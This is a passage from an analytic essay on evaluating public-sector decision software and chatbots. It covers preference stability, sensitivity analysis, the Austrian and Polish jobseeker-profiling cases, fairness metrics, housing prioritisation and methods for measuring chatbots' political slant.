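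People's positions would not have revealed the two main clusters, since employees made up 45% of one and 49% of the other. But the small clusters need confirmation. The researchers estimated seven overlapping preferences from only 20 choices per person, and clustering software will sort even noisy estimates into groups. They did not repeat any questions on another day, so nobody knows whether the same 22 people would be grouped together again. The sample was also unusual, as 95% said they had helped develop a machine-learning model.

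### When switching changes the winner

A verdict can be reliable even when individual answers are unstable. Suppose 60 of 100 people usually prefer A and 40 usually prefer B, and each person has a 15% chance of giving the opposite answer on a particular day. On average, 60 × 0.85 = 51 of A's usual supporters and 40 × 0.15 = 6 of B's will choose A, so the expected result is 57 to 43 in favor of A.

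If the rate is the same on both sides, A stays ahead in expectation at any rate below 50%. The result can change if one side switches more:

| A's supporters who switch | B's supporters who switch | Expected result, A to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 60 to 40 |
| 15% | 15% | 57 to 43 |
| 20% | 10% | 52 to 48 |
| 20% | 0% | 48 to 52 |
| 30% | 15% | 48 to 52 |

If B's supporters never switch, A falls behind once more than one in six of its own supporters do. Such one-sided switching could happen if most people lean slightly towards A while a minority has a lot at stake in B. It may also help explain why removing inconsistent raters reversed some verdicts on harm in Ghafouri and colleagues' chatbot data, since those raters tended to be more lenient. A retest should therefore count switches in each direction, because an overall rate could hide the imbalance.

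These results are averages, and a small panel's result can easily differ from them. If each person has a 15% chance of switching, A would lose about 2% of the time among 100 people split 60 to 40. Among ten people split 6 to 4, it would lose 13% of the time and tie another 28%. Keswani and colleagues found more switching on close questions, so those need their own switching rate.

With more than two options, the voting rule affects how well a result survives random errors. Heilman (2022), in *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting*, conjectured that the Borda count preserves the outcome best among a class of fair rules that never elect an option that would lose to every other head to head. He derived this for three candidates when the corrupted votes are almost unrelated to the originals, which is far more noise than in the kidney surveys.

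Some inconsistency is even useful. If people always chose the option they preferred, slight and strong preferences would produce identical votes. If people waver more when they care less, as in the Bradley-Terry model, the size of a majority says something about how strongly people feel. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) uses a model of this kind to limit how far the Borda winner can fall short in a very large electorate:

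highest total benefit of any option / total benefit of the Borda winner ≤ β(1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

The parameter β is higher when people more reliably choose what benefits them. The limit is about 2.2 when β is 1 and about 10 when β is 10. The guarantee is therefore weaker for more consistent voters, because it is harder to tell from their votes how much they care.

### Changing preferences and the same best option

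Kuller, Beutler and Lienert (2023), in *Preference change in stakeholder group-decision processes in the public sector*, studied whether preferences change over months and whether such changes affect decisions. They followed three real public planning processes, each with three to five workshops several months apart. Participants repeatedly ranked the project's objectives, and the researchers collected 200 questionnaires from 100 stakeholders.

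Individuals and whole groups often changed their preferences, and the changes did not steadily diminish. People's highest-ranked objectives were relatively stable, and people who kept attending came to agree somewhat more. Demographics and personal experience did not explain the changes. Yet neither these changes nor disagreements between stakeholders affected which options came out best and worst.

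This is encouraging evidence, partly because the gaps were much longer than in the kidney surveys. But people filled in only two questionnaires on average, so many can have provided at most one comparison. The result also depends on the options. Suppose one plan scores 0.8 for reliability and 0.6 for cost, and another scores 0.5 and 0.7. The first plan wins as long as reliability has more than 25% of the weight, so a group could reduce that weight from 70% to 40% without changing the decision. In the hardest kidney pairs, by contrast, a small change in weights could easily reverse the choice.

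### Testing whether a ranking survives

In a sensitivity analysis, evaluators change the inputs and recalculate to see how much the result depends on them. Lienert, Andersson and colleagues (2022) did this for a flood-warning system in western Africa in *The role of multi-criteria decision analysis in a transdisciplinary process*. The same project also provided data for Kuller and colleagues. Stakeholders from 17 countries helped define ten objectives and design 11 possible systems. Experts predicted how well each system would meet each objective, and the researchers calculated results separately for six sets of weights from different groups.

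In a weighted sum, a strength in one area can fully compensate for a weakness in another. The groups rejected this, so Lienert and colleagues used a formula that penalises weaknesses:

total value = (w₁ × v₁^γ + w₂ × v₂^γ + …)^(1/γ)

Each w is a weight and each v is a score from 0 to 1. If γ is 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted sum. The researchers set γ to 0.2. Suppose accuracy and speed have equal weights, and one system scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.1 for speed, while another scores 0.45 for both. The weighted sum gives the uneven system 0.50 and the balanced one 0.45. With γ at 0.2, the uneven system drops to 0.34 and the balanced one stays at 0.45.

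Lienert and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulations with different values for the experts' uncertain predictions, and repeated the analysis with other formulas and weights. They compared rankings using a correlation that is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. When they replaced their formula with a weighted sum, the new rankings had correlations of 0.53 to 0.86 with the original ones, depending on the group, and many systems changed places. The two best systems, which stakeholders had designed to need few resources and to work in difficult conditions, kept their positions.

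The largest change came from one group of French-speaking emergency managers, where some members disagreed with the group's weights. The ranking based on their alternative weights had a correlation of only 0.31 with the group's original ranking and was much closer to the other groups' rankings. Without this check, the researchers might have reported a conflict between professions that was partly a disagreement within one group.

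The ranking was stable among the people consulted, who mostly represented public agencies and expert organisations. Residents of flood-prone areas might have weighted the objectives differently. A system can also rank first without being good enough. In a later survey of 12 users, four rated the working system's accuracy below the level at which they had said they would stop using it. Yet all 12 said they would use it in future, so a minimum standard based on what people say they will tolerate also needs checking.

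### A verdict that readers can check

An evaluation should report the result for each position, how often people changed their answers on a retest, and whether the ranking survives plausible changes in weights and answers. For the bus software, the report might look like this, with invented retest figures:

| What to report | Result for the bus software |
|---|---|
| Verdict by position | Town passengers prefer A, drivers prefer B and village passengers prefer C |
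| Retest | 12% of town passengers no longer choose A, and nobody else changes their first choice |
| Changed answers | A loses its majority if more than 9% of town passengers abandon it and nobody joins them |
| Changed weights | C overtakes A on average rating if village passengers have more than 31% of the weight |
| Changed rule | A wins by majority or average, B by Borda count, and C with equal group weights or a minimum of 5 |

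The fourth row is probably the most useful to a bus company. Village passengers make up 10% of the sample, so the company can ask whether their stake justifies tripling their influence. The Borda result is more fragile, since A would win if six drivers swapped their second and third choices.

Evaluators should set the range of plausible changes before they see the results, and base it on evidence about the system being evaluated, such as the weights that different groups propose and the switching rates in a retest. *A Participatory Learning Framework for Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) observes that participatory approaches to AI remain largely specific to their context. The weights that suited a food charity in Pittsburgh, for example, may be unacceptable to a bus company's passengers.

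## Political assumptions in public-sector systems and their evaluation

A survey can show which bus timetable passengers prefer, but somebody has already decided how many buses there will be. That decision depends on a view of what a city owes people without cars. Software for public agencies contains many such political assumptions, by which we mean contestable views about who owes what to whom or who should decide. An evaluator who asks people only about the finished system will usually take the same assumptions for granted.

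Political assumptions can enter a system through its goal, the outcome it predicts, the variables it uses, the cut-offs between its scores, and the action each score triggers. Austria's software for sorting jobseekers provides an example of each.

### Three classes of jobseeker in Austria

In October 2018 the Public Employment Service Austria (AMS) announced plans for software that would estimate people's chances of finding work. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, analysed the agency's technical and policy documents. The software was to sort jobseekers into three classes:

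| Class | Predicted chances | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High | more than 66% chance of at least 3 months' work within the next 7 months | less, because they would probably find work anyway |
| Middle | everyone else | most of the money for training and similar programmes |
| Low | less than 25% chance of at least 6 months' work within the next 2 years | less, with supervision by an outside organisation |

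The goal was to get the most out of a limited budget. The AMS said that, in its experience, expensive programmes did little to improve the hiring chances of people in the high and low classes. Another agency might think the state owes the most help to people with the worst prospects. It could use the same predictions and spend most of its money on the low class, and better predictions would not show which agency was right.

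The predicted outcome was a number of months in work, so a badly paid job counted as much as a good one. The software also predicted who would find work, not who would benefit from help. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) illustrates the difference with two students who are both likely to drop out of college. One is struggling academically and the other plans to leave to run a start-up, so academic counselling would help the first much more. Two jobseekers with the same low score could differ in the same way if one needs a language course and the other has an illness that no course would help.

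The variables included gender and care duties. In an example model in the documentation, being female lowered a person's score by 0.14, and care duties counted only for women. The head of the AMS defended this by saying that care duties had very little effect on men's prospects in the data. The agency said the system captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market.

The 0.14 deduction could help some women and harm others. Suppose that it is a change in log-odds, as is usual in models of this kind, and that it applies to both predictions. A man with a 68% chance of finding work soon would be in the high class. A woman with the same record would have a chance of about 65%, which would put her in the middle class, where she would get more support. At the lower cut-off, a man with a 26% chance would be in the middle class, while a woman with the same record would have a chance of about 23%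 and drop into the low class.

The cut-offs are also a policy choice. If the AMS had raised the lower one from 25% to 30%, everyone between the two figures would have moved from the best-supported class to a less supported one without any change in their prospects. Surveys of preferences can sometimes help to set a cut-off. Narayanan describes a study of pretrial detention in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson (2022) asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Respondents considered even short spells in jail very harmful. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk score can pick out defendants dangerous enough to justify detaining them.

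A low score in Austria had a narrower effect than "less support" suggests. According to PPC Land, a trade publication that reported on the court case over the system, people in the low class could still use 90–95% of the support measures but not expensive specialised training. That percentage is a poor guide to the money involved, though, because the excluded measures were the most expensive.

### Lawful but abandoned

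The AMS tested the software but never introduced it nationwide. In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned it from the start of 2021 for lack of a legal basis, according to an official answer to the Austrian Parliament. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December, and the authority appealed. In 2023 the supreme administrative court overturned the lower court's decision and ordered a new review. The authority had argued that only internal guidelines gave advisers the final say, and that these did not bind the AMS (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023).

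The Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again on 1 September 2025. It found that advisers kept full control over decisions, so the system did not break the European ban on certain fully automated decisions (Eurofound, *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR*, 2025). The authority could still lodge an extraordinary appeal.

Eurofound adds that the ruling supports the system's continued use, but in autumn 2020 the AMS had to delete the data and everything it had developed, losing almost all of the roughly 2.5 million euros invested. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said after the ruling that the agency would not revive the project, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. He added that anyone building such a tool today would probably use AI instead of the regression models of that time.

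The ruling concerns who makes the decision and does not address the other assumptions. PPC Land reports that the AMS trained advisers to correct the software and monitored whether they were simply accepting its scores. An adviser can correct a prediction by moving a jobseeker from the low class to the middle one, but has no say in whether that class should get the most money.

### Code that departed from the law in Poland

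Poland's employment offices used a profiling algorithm from 2014 to 2019. It advised caseworkers on how to sort unemployed people into three groups with different obligations and access to programmes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, compared the algorithm with the legislation behind it and found discrepancies that affected people's social and employment rights.

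Some differences between a law and the code that implements it are unavoidable, because software needs exact definitions where a statute may be vague. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur argue that the Polish discrepancies went far beyond this and reflected political decisions made out of public view. Earlier research had suggested that programmers and data analysts gain power when a state turns law into code, but in Poland the labour ministry and the employment service made many of the decisions.

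The ministry had reason to use software in this way because it could not directly tell the employment offices, which local governments had run since 2000, whom to put on a programme. It could, and did, propose legislation and develop the offices' computer systems.

Suppose a law lets everyone who has been out of work for a year apply for training, but the software puts some of these people in a group whose list of options leaves training out. Users might still rate the software as clear and helpful, because few of them would compare the list with the statute. An evaluator has to make that comparison separately. It is easier if the structure of the code matches that of the legislation, as Bench-Capon and Coenen recommended in 1992.

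Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled on procedural grounds that the algorithm violated data-protection standards, and a later government then withdrew it. The Austrian and Polish cases both depended on questions of data protection and procedure, so neither outcome shows whether it was fair to give some unemployed people less help than others.

### What official records keep

Evaluations also make political assumptions, including about which objections count. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, studied 22 documents about public-sector technology in three American places, mostly official ones such as contracts, ordinances and evaluations, but also community documents and news reports. They claim that official records include the kinds of feedback an agency can easily use and omit those that would most limit its power, especially demands not to deploy a system. They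 call this the "legibility trap", after the political scientist James Scott's account of how states simplify what they administer.

For each document, they noted whether affected people spoke for themselves, how the text described their contribution and the agency's decision, and where their views appeared. They also looked for objections that people had made elsewhere but the official text left out.

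| Place and technology | What the records kept | What they left out, according to Pandey and Saxena |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County: scores for reports of child abuse | concerns about data security, technical checks | the objection to treating poverty as a sign of risk |
| Detroit: facial recognition for police | opposition to renewing the contract, the vote to extend it | the demand not to use the technology, the criticism of surveillance of Black residents |
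| Oakland: rules for police surveillance | consultation as a legal requirement, annual reports | the police's refusal to hand over documents |

The claim is most convincing for Allegheny County, where Cheng and colleagues interviewed parents and social-work students about fairness. One county document describes community engagement as a priority and mentions six project meetings. Another lists the people consulted, including caseworkers, managers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. None of the documents lists affected families as participants. In separate research from 2019, families objected to treating poverty as a sign that parents might mistreat their children. The official documents don't mention this objection.

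The county's ethical review concentrated on accuracy. The review said it was hard to conceive of an ethical argument against using the most accurate instrument. But poverty could help predict a future investigation and still be something the county should not hold against a family. An evaluation that measures only accuracy and racial disparities cannot address that objection.

The evidence from Detroit is weaker. The police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. When the council voted on extending the contract in September 2020, the activist Tawana Petty said that Detroit was using the technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate answered that victims of crime want every available tool. Pandey and Saxena argue that this answer turned her criticism of racial injustice into just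 another preference for the council to weigh.

However, their source for the exchange is a report by the radio station WDET, which is little evidence of what the city's own records left out. By their own account, the records include the opposition to renewing the contract, which is very close to a demand to stop using the technology. The council seems to have heard that demand and voted against it. Even if the vote was wrong, that doesn't mean the record concealed the opposition.

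In 2021 Detroit began requiring a public hearing and a council vote before the police could deploy new surveillance technology. The ordinance makes an exception for emergencies and lets the police decide what counts as one. Petty warned that the police could use the exception repeatedly to avoid the rule.

Oakland's rules are stronger. The city council may approve surveillance technology only after considering the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena attribute the city's partial success to four conditions: a power to refuse that was in place before any particular proposal, a body outside the police, a burden of proof on the agency, and annual reviews. But the commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney's office had withheld documents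 the commission requested.

Pandey and Saxena chose the three places because they differed in how participation worked, and all three had organised opposition, so the study can't show how common the pattern is. They settled coding disagreements by discussion and did not measure how often they had agreed. The lack of such a measure matters most for judgments about what a document leaves out.

### First choices and unequal schools

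Participation can also fail when everyone affected gets a say. From 2011, San Francisco's school district let families rank as many schools as they liked, including all 72 elementary schools, and used an algorithm to satisfy the rankings as far as places allowed. Robertson and Salehi studied this system in *What if I Don’t Like any of the Choices?* (2020), using the district's policy documents and interviews with parents.

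The district gave priority to children from neighbourhoods with the lowest-performing schools. Most of these children got into their first choice, but many still went to under-served schools. An evaluator who judged the system by the share of families who got their first choice would have called this a success.

Robertson and Salehi identify three assumptions behind such systems. The first is that people have fixed preferences among the available options. In San Francisco, parents relied heavily on what other parents told them, and well-off white parents said their peers favoured a few schools reputed to be the best.

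Such systems also assume that a ranking expresses everything relevant that a family wants. In Oakland, a council of African American parents wanted the district to create excellent programmes in poorer neighbourhoods, so that children would not have to leave their communities, but the school rankings did not express this.

The third assumption is that satisfying individual preferences produces the best result for the group. The district had pursued diverse classrooms and equal access to education for over forty years, but families' first choices were themselves segregated. In 2018 the district voted to stop using the system and redesign it.

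Preferences can still be useful. Robertson and Salehi think preferences work better when people have similar power and resources. They suggest asking families to weight features of schools, comment on the algorithm's priorities and discuss the results publicly. In 2014 the district considered giving local children priority over children from under-served neighbourhoods. A simulation showed that this would make access less equal, and the district rejected the proposal. Families could have used the same simulation to judge the proposal by its likely effects on everyone.

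Overriding families' rankings would also involve a political assumption. A district that sends a child to a third-choice school to make a classroom more diverse has decided that the shared goal justifies the disadvantage to that family. Many people would agree, but the district needs an argument for it, just as it does for satisfying the rankings.

### What equal error rates leave out

Many evaluations judge fairness by comparing a system's errors across groups. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported on COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had labelled Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants.

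Narayanan asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if the two error rates had been equal. Courts would still detain people for crimes they might commit in future, and defendants might still be unable to understand or challenge their scores. He claims that equalizing the error rates would not resolve these objections, though he doesn't claim the objections are decisive.

He calls the focus on such statistics a category error because he thinks fairness belongs to the whole process by which an institution makes decisions, including its rules, staff and appeals, rather than to the algorithm alone. The effect of risk scores on bail in Kentucky supports him. White defendants benefited more than Black defendants, mainly because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed cities. Within a county, both groups benefited about equally.

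For example, suppose the scores raise release rates by 20 percentage points in rural counties and by 5 points in cities. If 80% of white defendants and 20% of Black defendants live in rural counties, release rates rise by 17 points for white defendants and 8 points for Black defendants. Testing the algorithm alone would not reveal this gap.

Tests for bias can also distract from whether a tool works. Narayanan notes that companies selling automated hiring tools often advertise that they have passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let independent researchers test whether its scores predict job performance. Software that picked applicants at random would select men and women at about the same rate, so it could pass such an audit even though its choices would not predict job performance.

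In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited a whole hiring process at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, where analysts use a commercial platform to find candidates for employers. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies over five years. Men and women had almost identical results overall, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, women reached the shortlist at 79% of the men's rate. The overall gap shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 points in 2022, so the year of an audit could affect its conclusion.

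People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's labour force but were absent from the data. Galdón-Clavell found this by comparing the candidates with the city's workforce. Comparing success rates among candidates could not have detected it, because none of them were 55 or over. The audit was limited because its funding covered only bias and fairness and the platform's owner did not disclose how the software ranks people.

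Narayanan still thinks fairness statistics are useful as warning signs. Amazon, for example, scrapped a CV-screening tool that turned out to be biased by gender. But he thinks disputes about how far an institution should go to correct past injustice belong in democratic politics, by which he means public debate as well as elections.

This is hard to reconcile with Pandey and Saxena's view of Detroit, where an elected council debated facial recognition and voted for it. Pandey and Saxena think affected communities need authority that does not depend on the institution they are challenging. People who agree about every error rate could still disagree about whether the final say should belong to Detroit's voters, through their council, or to the residents under surveillance.

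### Who gets housed first

Even a perfectly accurate ranking can produce large differences between groups. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two ways to allocate a scarce resource. Under strict priority, an agency serves everyone in the first category before anyone in the second. Under weighted priority, it gives each category a fixed share.

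A hypothetical shelter houses 200 people in families and 800 single adults. Of its 200 refugees, 100 are in families, compared with 100 of its 800 other residents. Within each household type, everyone has an equal chance of getting permanent housing.

| Rule | Homes available | Refugees housed | Others housed | Refugees' chances compared with others' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families first | 100 | 25% | 6% | 4.0 times |
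| Families first | 600 | 75% | 56% | 1.3 times |
| Half the homes for each category | 100 | 16% | 9% | 1.8 times |

Neither rule mentions refugees. Refugees do better because they are more likely to be in families, and their relative advantage is greatest when homes are scarce. Splitting the homes reduces this advantage but houses 50 fewer people in families. If the city is right that families have the greater need, this is a drawback that the last column does not show.

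Moon and Guha's example uses data from shelters in a large North American city. If 5% of residents could get housing and families came first, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of other residents would be housed. The gap is only 1.1 percentage points, but refugees' chances would be about 26% higher. Giving 70% of the homes to families and 30% to single adults would reduce that 26% to 13%.

An evaluator must choose which gap to report. Moon and Guha suggest that officials may find the small difference in percentage points acceptable, while people waiting for a home notice that others are much more likely to get one. This is plausible, but their analysis is mathematical and they did not ask shelter residents. A survey could show residents both figures and ask which better describes what they think is unfair.

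### Rationing without an algorithm

An agency with more applicants than places has to ration the places somehow, and Moon and Guha say they don't want to delegitimise prioritisation. Abolishing the software would leave the shortage in place. Before Poland introduced profiling, fewer than 13 in 100 registered unemployed people got a place on an employment programme. The law gave priority to groups that covered about 90% of the unemployed, so staff still had to choose among the people who had priority.

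This is a good reply to anyone who objects to all ranking of people, but a less convincing defence of a particular ranking or of the budget that makes ranking necessary. Narayanan points out that agencies treat budgets as fixed although they spend money on collecting data and building models. Under some conditions, an agency can do more good by helping more people than by identifying the neediest more precisely. If a training course cost 5,000 euros, the 2.5 million euros that Austria lost on its software would have paid for 500 places. An evaluation could have compared these two uses of the money, even though the extra places would not have ended the shortage.

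Human discretion is political too. A caseworker may favour people who seem cooperative, and a judge may be lenient towards people from a similar background. In Barcelona, the analysts chose search terms and shortlisted candidates without recording their reasons, which makes their decisions as hard to inspect as the platform's.

Workers' discretion can also correct a system. A study that Pandey and Saxena cite found that Allegheny County's algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in the reports selected for investigation. Call workers reduced it to 9%. Kentucky's judges, by contrast, introduced a disparity between white and Black defendants. Neither people nor algorithms are neutral by default, so a fair evaluation of such software compares the agency's decisions with and without it on the same measures.

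### What documents cannot show

Pandey and Saxena's documents show only what agencies wrote down, so Allegheny County's staff may have discussed the objection about poverty and rejected it without recording that. Even if they never heard the objection, meeting with affected families might not have changed the decision. Detroit's council might have approved facial recognition under Oakland's rules, since a duty to consult doesn't guarantee a refusal.

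The comparison with Oakland can't settle this, because the cities differ in much more than their ordinances. Oakland already had a strong privacy movement, which helped to create its ordinance and could have influenced the council without it. Pandey and Saxena also report no case in which Oakland refused a technology. By 2021, 25 American jurisdictions had passed similar laws. Researchers could compare how often police proposals failed or changed before and after each law, and make the same comparison over the same period in similar cities without such a law.

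The documents would still matter after such a study. People who objected to a system can reasonably complain if the official account leaves out their objection, whatever the effect on decisions.

### Letting people reject the system

Surveys can record opposition to a whole system. The German conjoint survey in which citizens traded transparency for effectiveness let them choose to have no algorithm. Many other surveys make respondents choose between two versions of a system.

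Suppose a welfare office asks 100 people which of two versions of fraud-detection software they prefer, and 60 choose A while 40 choose B. If the office also offered "do not use this system" as an answer, 35 might choose A, 20 might choose B and 45 might reject both. Rejection would then be the most common answer, although 55 people would still choose one of the versions. Reporting the first result as 60% support for A would therefore mislead readers.

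For the third answer to have a clear meaning, respondents should know what would happen without the software, such as caseworkers choosing whom to investigate or the office checking claims at random. Someone who rejects both versions may object to the error rates, to any use of software for this purpose, or to the fraud investigations themselves. A follow-up question can show which of these reasons apply.

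But a survey answer doesn't oblige an agency to do anything. Pandey and Saxena want agencies to publish any demands that a system not be deployed, take on the burden of justifying it, and pass an annual review to keep using it. An agency could also state before a survey how it will respond if most people in an affected group reject the system. It might promise to stop, hold a public vote or give written reasons for going ahead.

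The timing of a survey affects what its results can change. Detroit's police had held their facial-recognition contract for about three years when the council voted on extending it. A survey before the first contract could have measured whether residents wanted the technology at all, when refusing it would not have meant taking a tool away from the police.

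## Measuring political slant in chatbots

Software that sorts jobseekers contains political assumptions in its goals and cut-offs. A chatbot can also take sides openly, by arguing for one party's position when someone asks about taxes or immigration. Researchers call this tendency political slant or bias, and mostly measure it in one of three ways:

| Method | What goes in | What researchers score | What counts as neutral |
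|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Fixed statements with a list of possible answers | Which answers the chatbot picks | The middle of the questionnaire's scale |
| Analysis of open-ended answers | Requests like those of ordinary users | Which arguments, opinions or partisan terms appear in the text | Usually, similar treatment of both sides |
| Ratings by partisans | The chatbot's answers to political questions | Which party each answer seems to favour | Raters see no lean towards either party |

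A chatbot can be neutral by one of these definitions and slanted by another. For example, a chatbot that always gives the arguments for both sides and then always recommends the Democratic policy would score as neutral on a count of one-sided answers but as left-leaning on a questionnaire.

### Questionnaires

The most common questionnaire in this research is the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree with each statement, but there is no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers places them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. The middle of each scale depends on which statements the quiz includes. A respondent can score in the middle by giving strongly left-wing answers to half the questions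 and strongly right-wing answers to the rest.

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* also gave chatbots Pew Research's Political Typology Quiz, which uses a different reference point because it compares a respondent with the American population.

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (January 2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues tested how far the compass results depend on how researchers ask the questions. Ten of the 12 earlier studies they found had instructed models to pick one of the four options. Without that instruction, four of the ten models they tested never picked one, and even the most compliant picked one only 76% of the time. Of 100 sampled answers that didn't fit the format, 63 gave arguments for both sides. They then tried increasingly forceful instructions, including a warning that the user's grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 mostly complied, but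 GPT-4 almost never did.

Small changes in wording also changed the results. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" each statement, its position moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), further left and more libertarian. The move was larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart. Across ten paraphrases, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements. Wording affects people's answers too, but the researchers considered the models much less stable. Still, both models in this experiment stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart throughout, so the direction of their lean was more reliable than its size.

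The same two models gave different answers again when asked for a blog post or an opinion piece. On about a third of the statements, they mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format and mostly disagreed in the longer text. They never switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing. On economic questions, the answers moved to the right more often than to the left, but this may be partly because the models disagreed more readily in essays.

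Newer models seem more consistent. Antipov (2026) reports in *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники* that reordering and rewording the questions barely changed the results for 16 leading models. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* had anticipated that better training might make models more consistent. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the compass test partly on the grounds that earlier research found that models lean the same way on different questionnaires. It concedes that fixed choices cannot capture everything a model would say in its own words.

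Consistent answers aren't enough to establish a chatbot's slant, since a model can reliably give an answer that users would rarely see. A model that refuses to answer has no position to plot, so *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) measures refusals separately from the views a model expresses. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single left-right scale is not enough. When models classified news articles, they often labelled neutral ones as left-leaning, which a questionnaire about the models' own views would not have revealed.

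Forced choices can still reveal a strong lean. Before the 2026 midterm elections, the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. A model with no lean would be unlikely to favour one party so heavily. But some of the lean may come from what the models found online, since Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers. OpenAI objected that the researchers used a developer interface and that the results do not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

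### Open-ended answers

One way to score longer answers, as Rozado does, is to compare a model's vocabulary with the two-word terms that one party in the US Congress uses much more than the other. This doesn't require judging which arguments are good, but a text can use one party's vocabulary while criticising its policies.

Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes how a Swedish team gave six models 77 writing tasks on 107 political issues. The team classified about 148,000 texts as for, against or neutral on each issue, then compared them with Swedish parties' positions in the 2026 election campaign. The models favoured no single party and usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT's texts were mostly neutral, while Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender. So GPT's strong preference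 for Democrats under a forced choice doesn't mean it writes partisan texts when people ask it for an analysis or a speech.

The instructions can matter as much as the model. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports a Washington Post test that counted how often chatbots gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments or both. Even Arya, which its developer says has conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

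The newspaper had told the models to write at most 30 words at a ninth-grade level. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* repeated the test for two models and removed the restrictions step by step:

| Test | GPT-5.5: only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8: only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
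| Without any of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without "fringe" questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The last step kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. For example, it excluded the question of whether the United States should conquer territory for resources, because most Republicans would also say no. This makes the test a fairer measure of bias between the parties, but the test no longer shows how a chatbot treats views that both parties reject.

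Requiring an answer only to mention both sides is also a lenient test. Under a stricter rule that counted any preference between the arguments, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers leaned at least slightly left, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. A report could therefore describe GPT-5.5 as one-sided in 16% of its answers or left-leaning in 73%, depending on the rule. Claude scored as more balanced on every measure in the replication, so the comparison between the two models is more reliable than either percentage.

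### Ratings by Democrats and Republicans

In a 2025 study, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans to judge the slant of chatbots' answers instead of writing a scoring rule. The researchers gave 24 models 30 questions on topics such as transgender rights, school vouchers and birthright citizenship. Respondents compared the answers without knowing which model had written them and judged which way each answer leaned. The study collected 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people, or about 18 each, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

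*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that respondents perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw a smaller one in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, which had the smallest. The models of Elon Musk's company xAI, which advertised them as unbiased, had the second-largest perceived slant.

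One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. Respondents thought the answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba leaned left. It included the claim that abolishing the death penalty "promotes fairness" but didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. The researchers also instructed models to take a neutral stance. Google's model then produced an answer with strong arguments from both sides and a note that the states disagree. Respondents generally found such answers less biased, better and more trustworthy, and the perceived slant fell most among Republicans.

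The neutral answers used more words such as "complex" and "balance", so some of the improvement may come from their cautious tone. Respondents who notice that an answer sounds careful may still not notice that it omits an argument they have never heard.

The agreement between parties is good evidence that complaints about left-leaning chatbots reflect more than Republican hostility to the companies, because Democrats had little reason to invent a slant towards their own side. But it doesn't show that the answers were wrong, since an accurate answer can help one party. Hall acknowledges that people may see false statements as neutral and true ones as biased.

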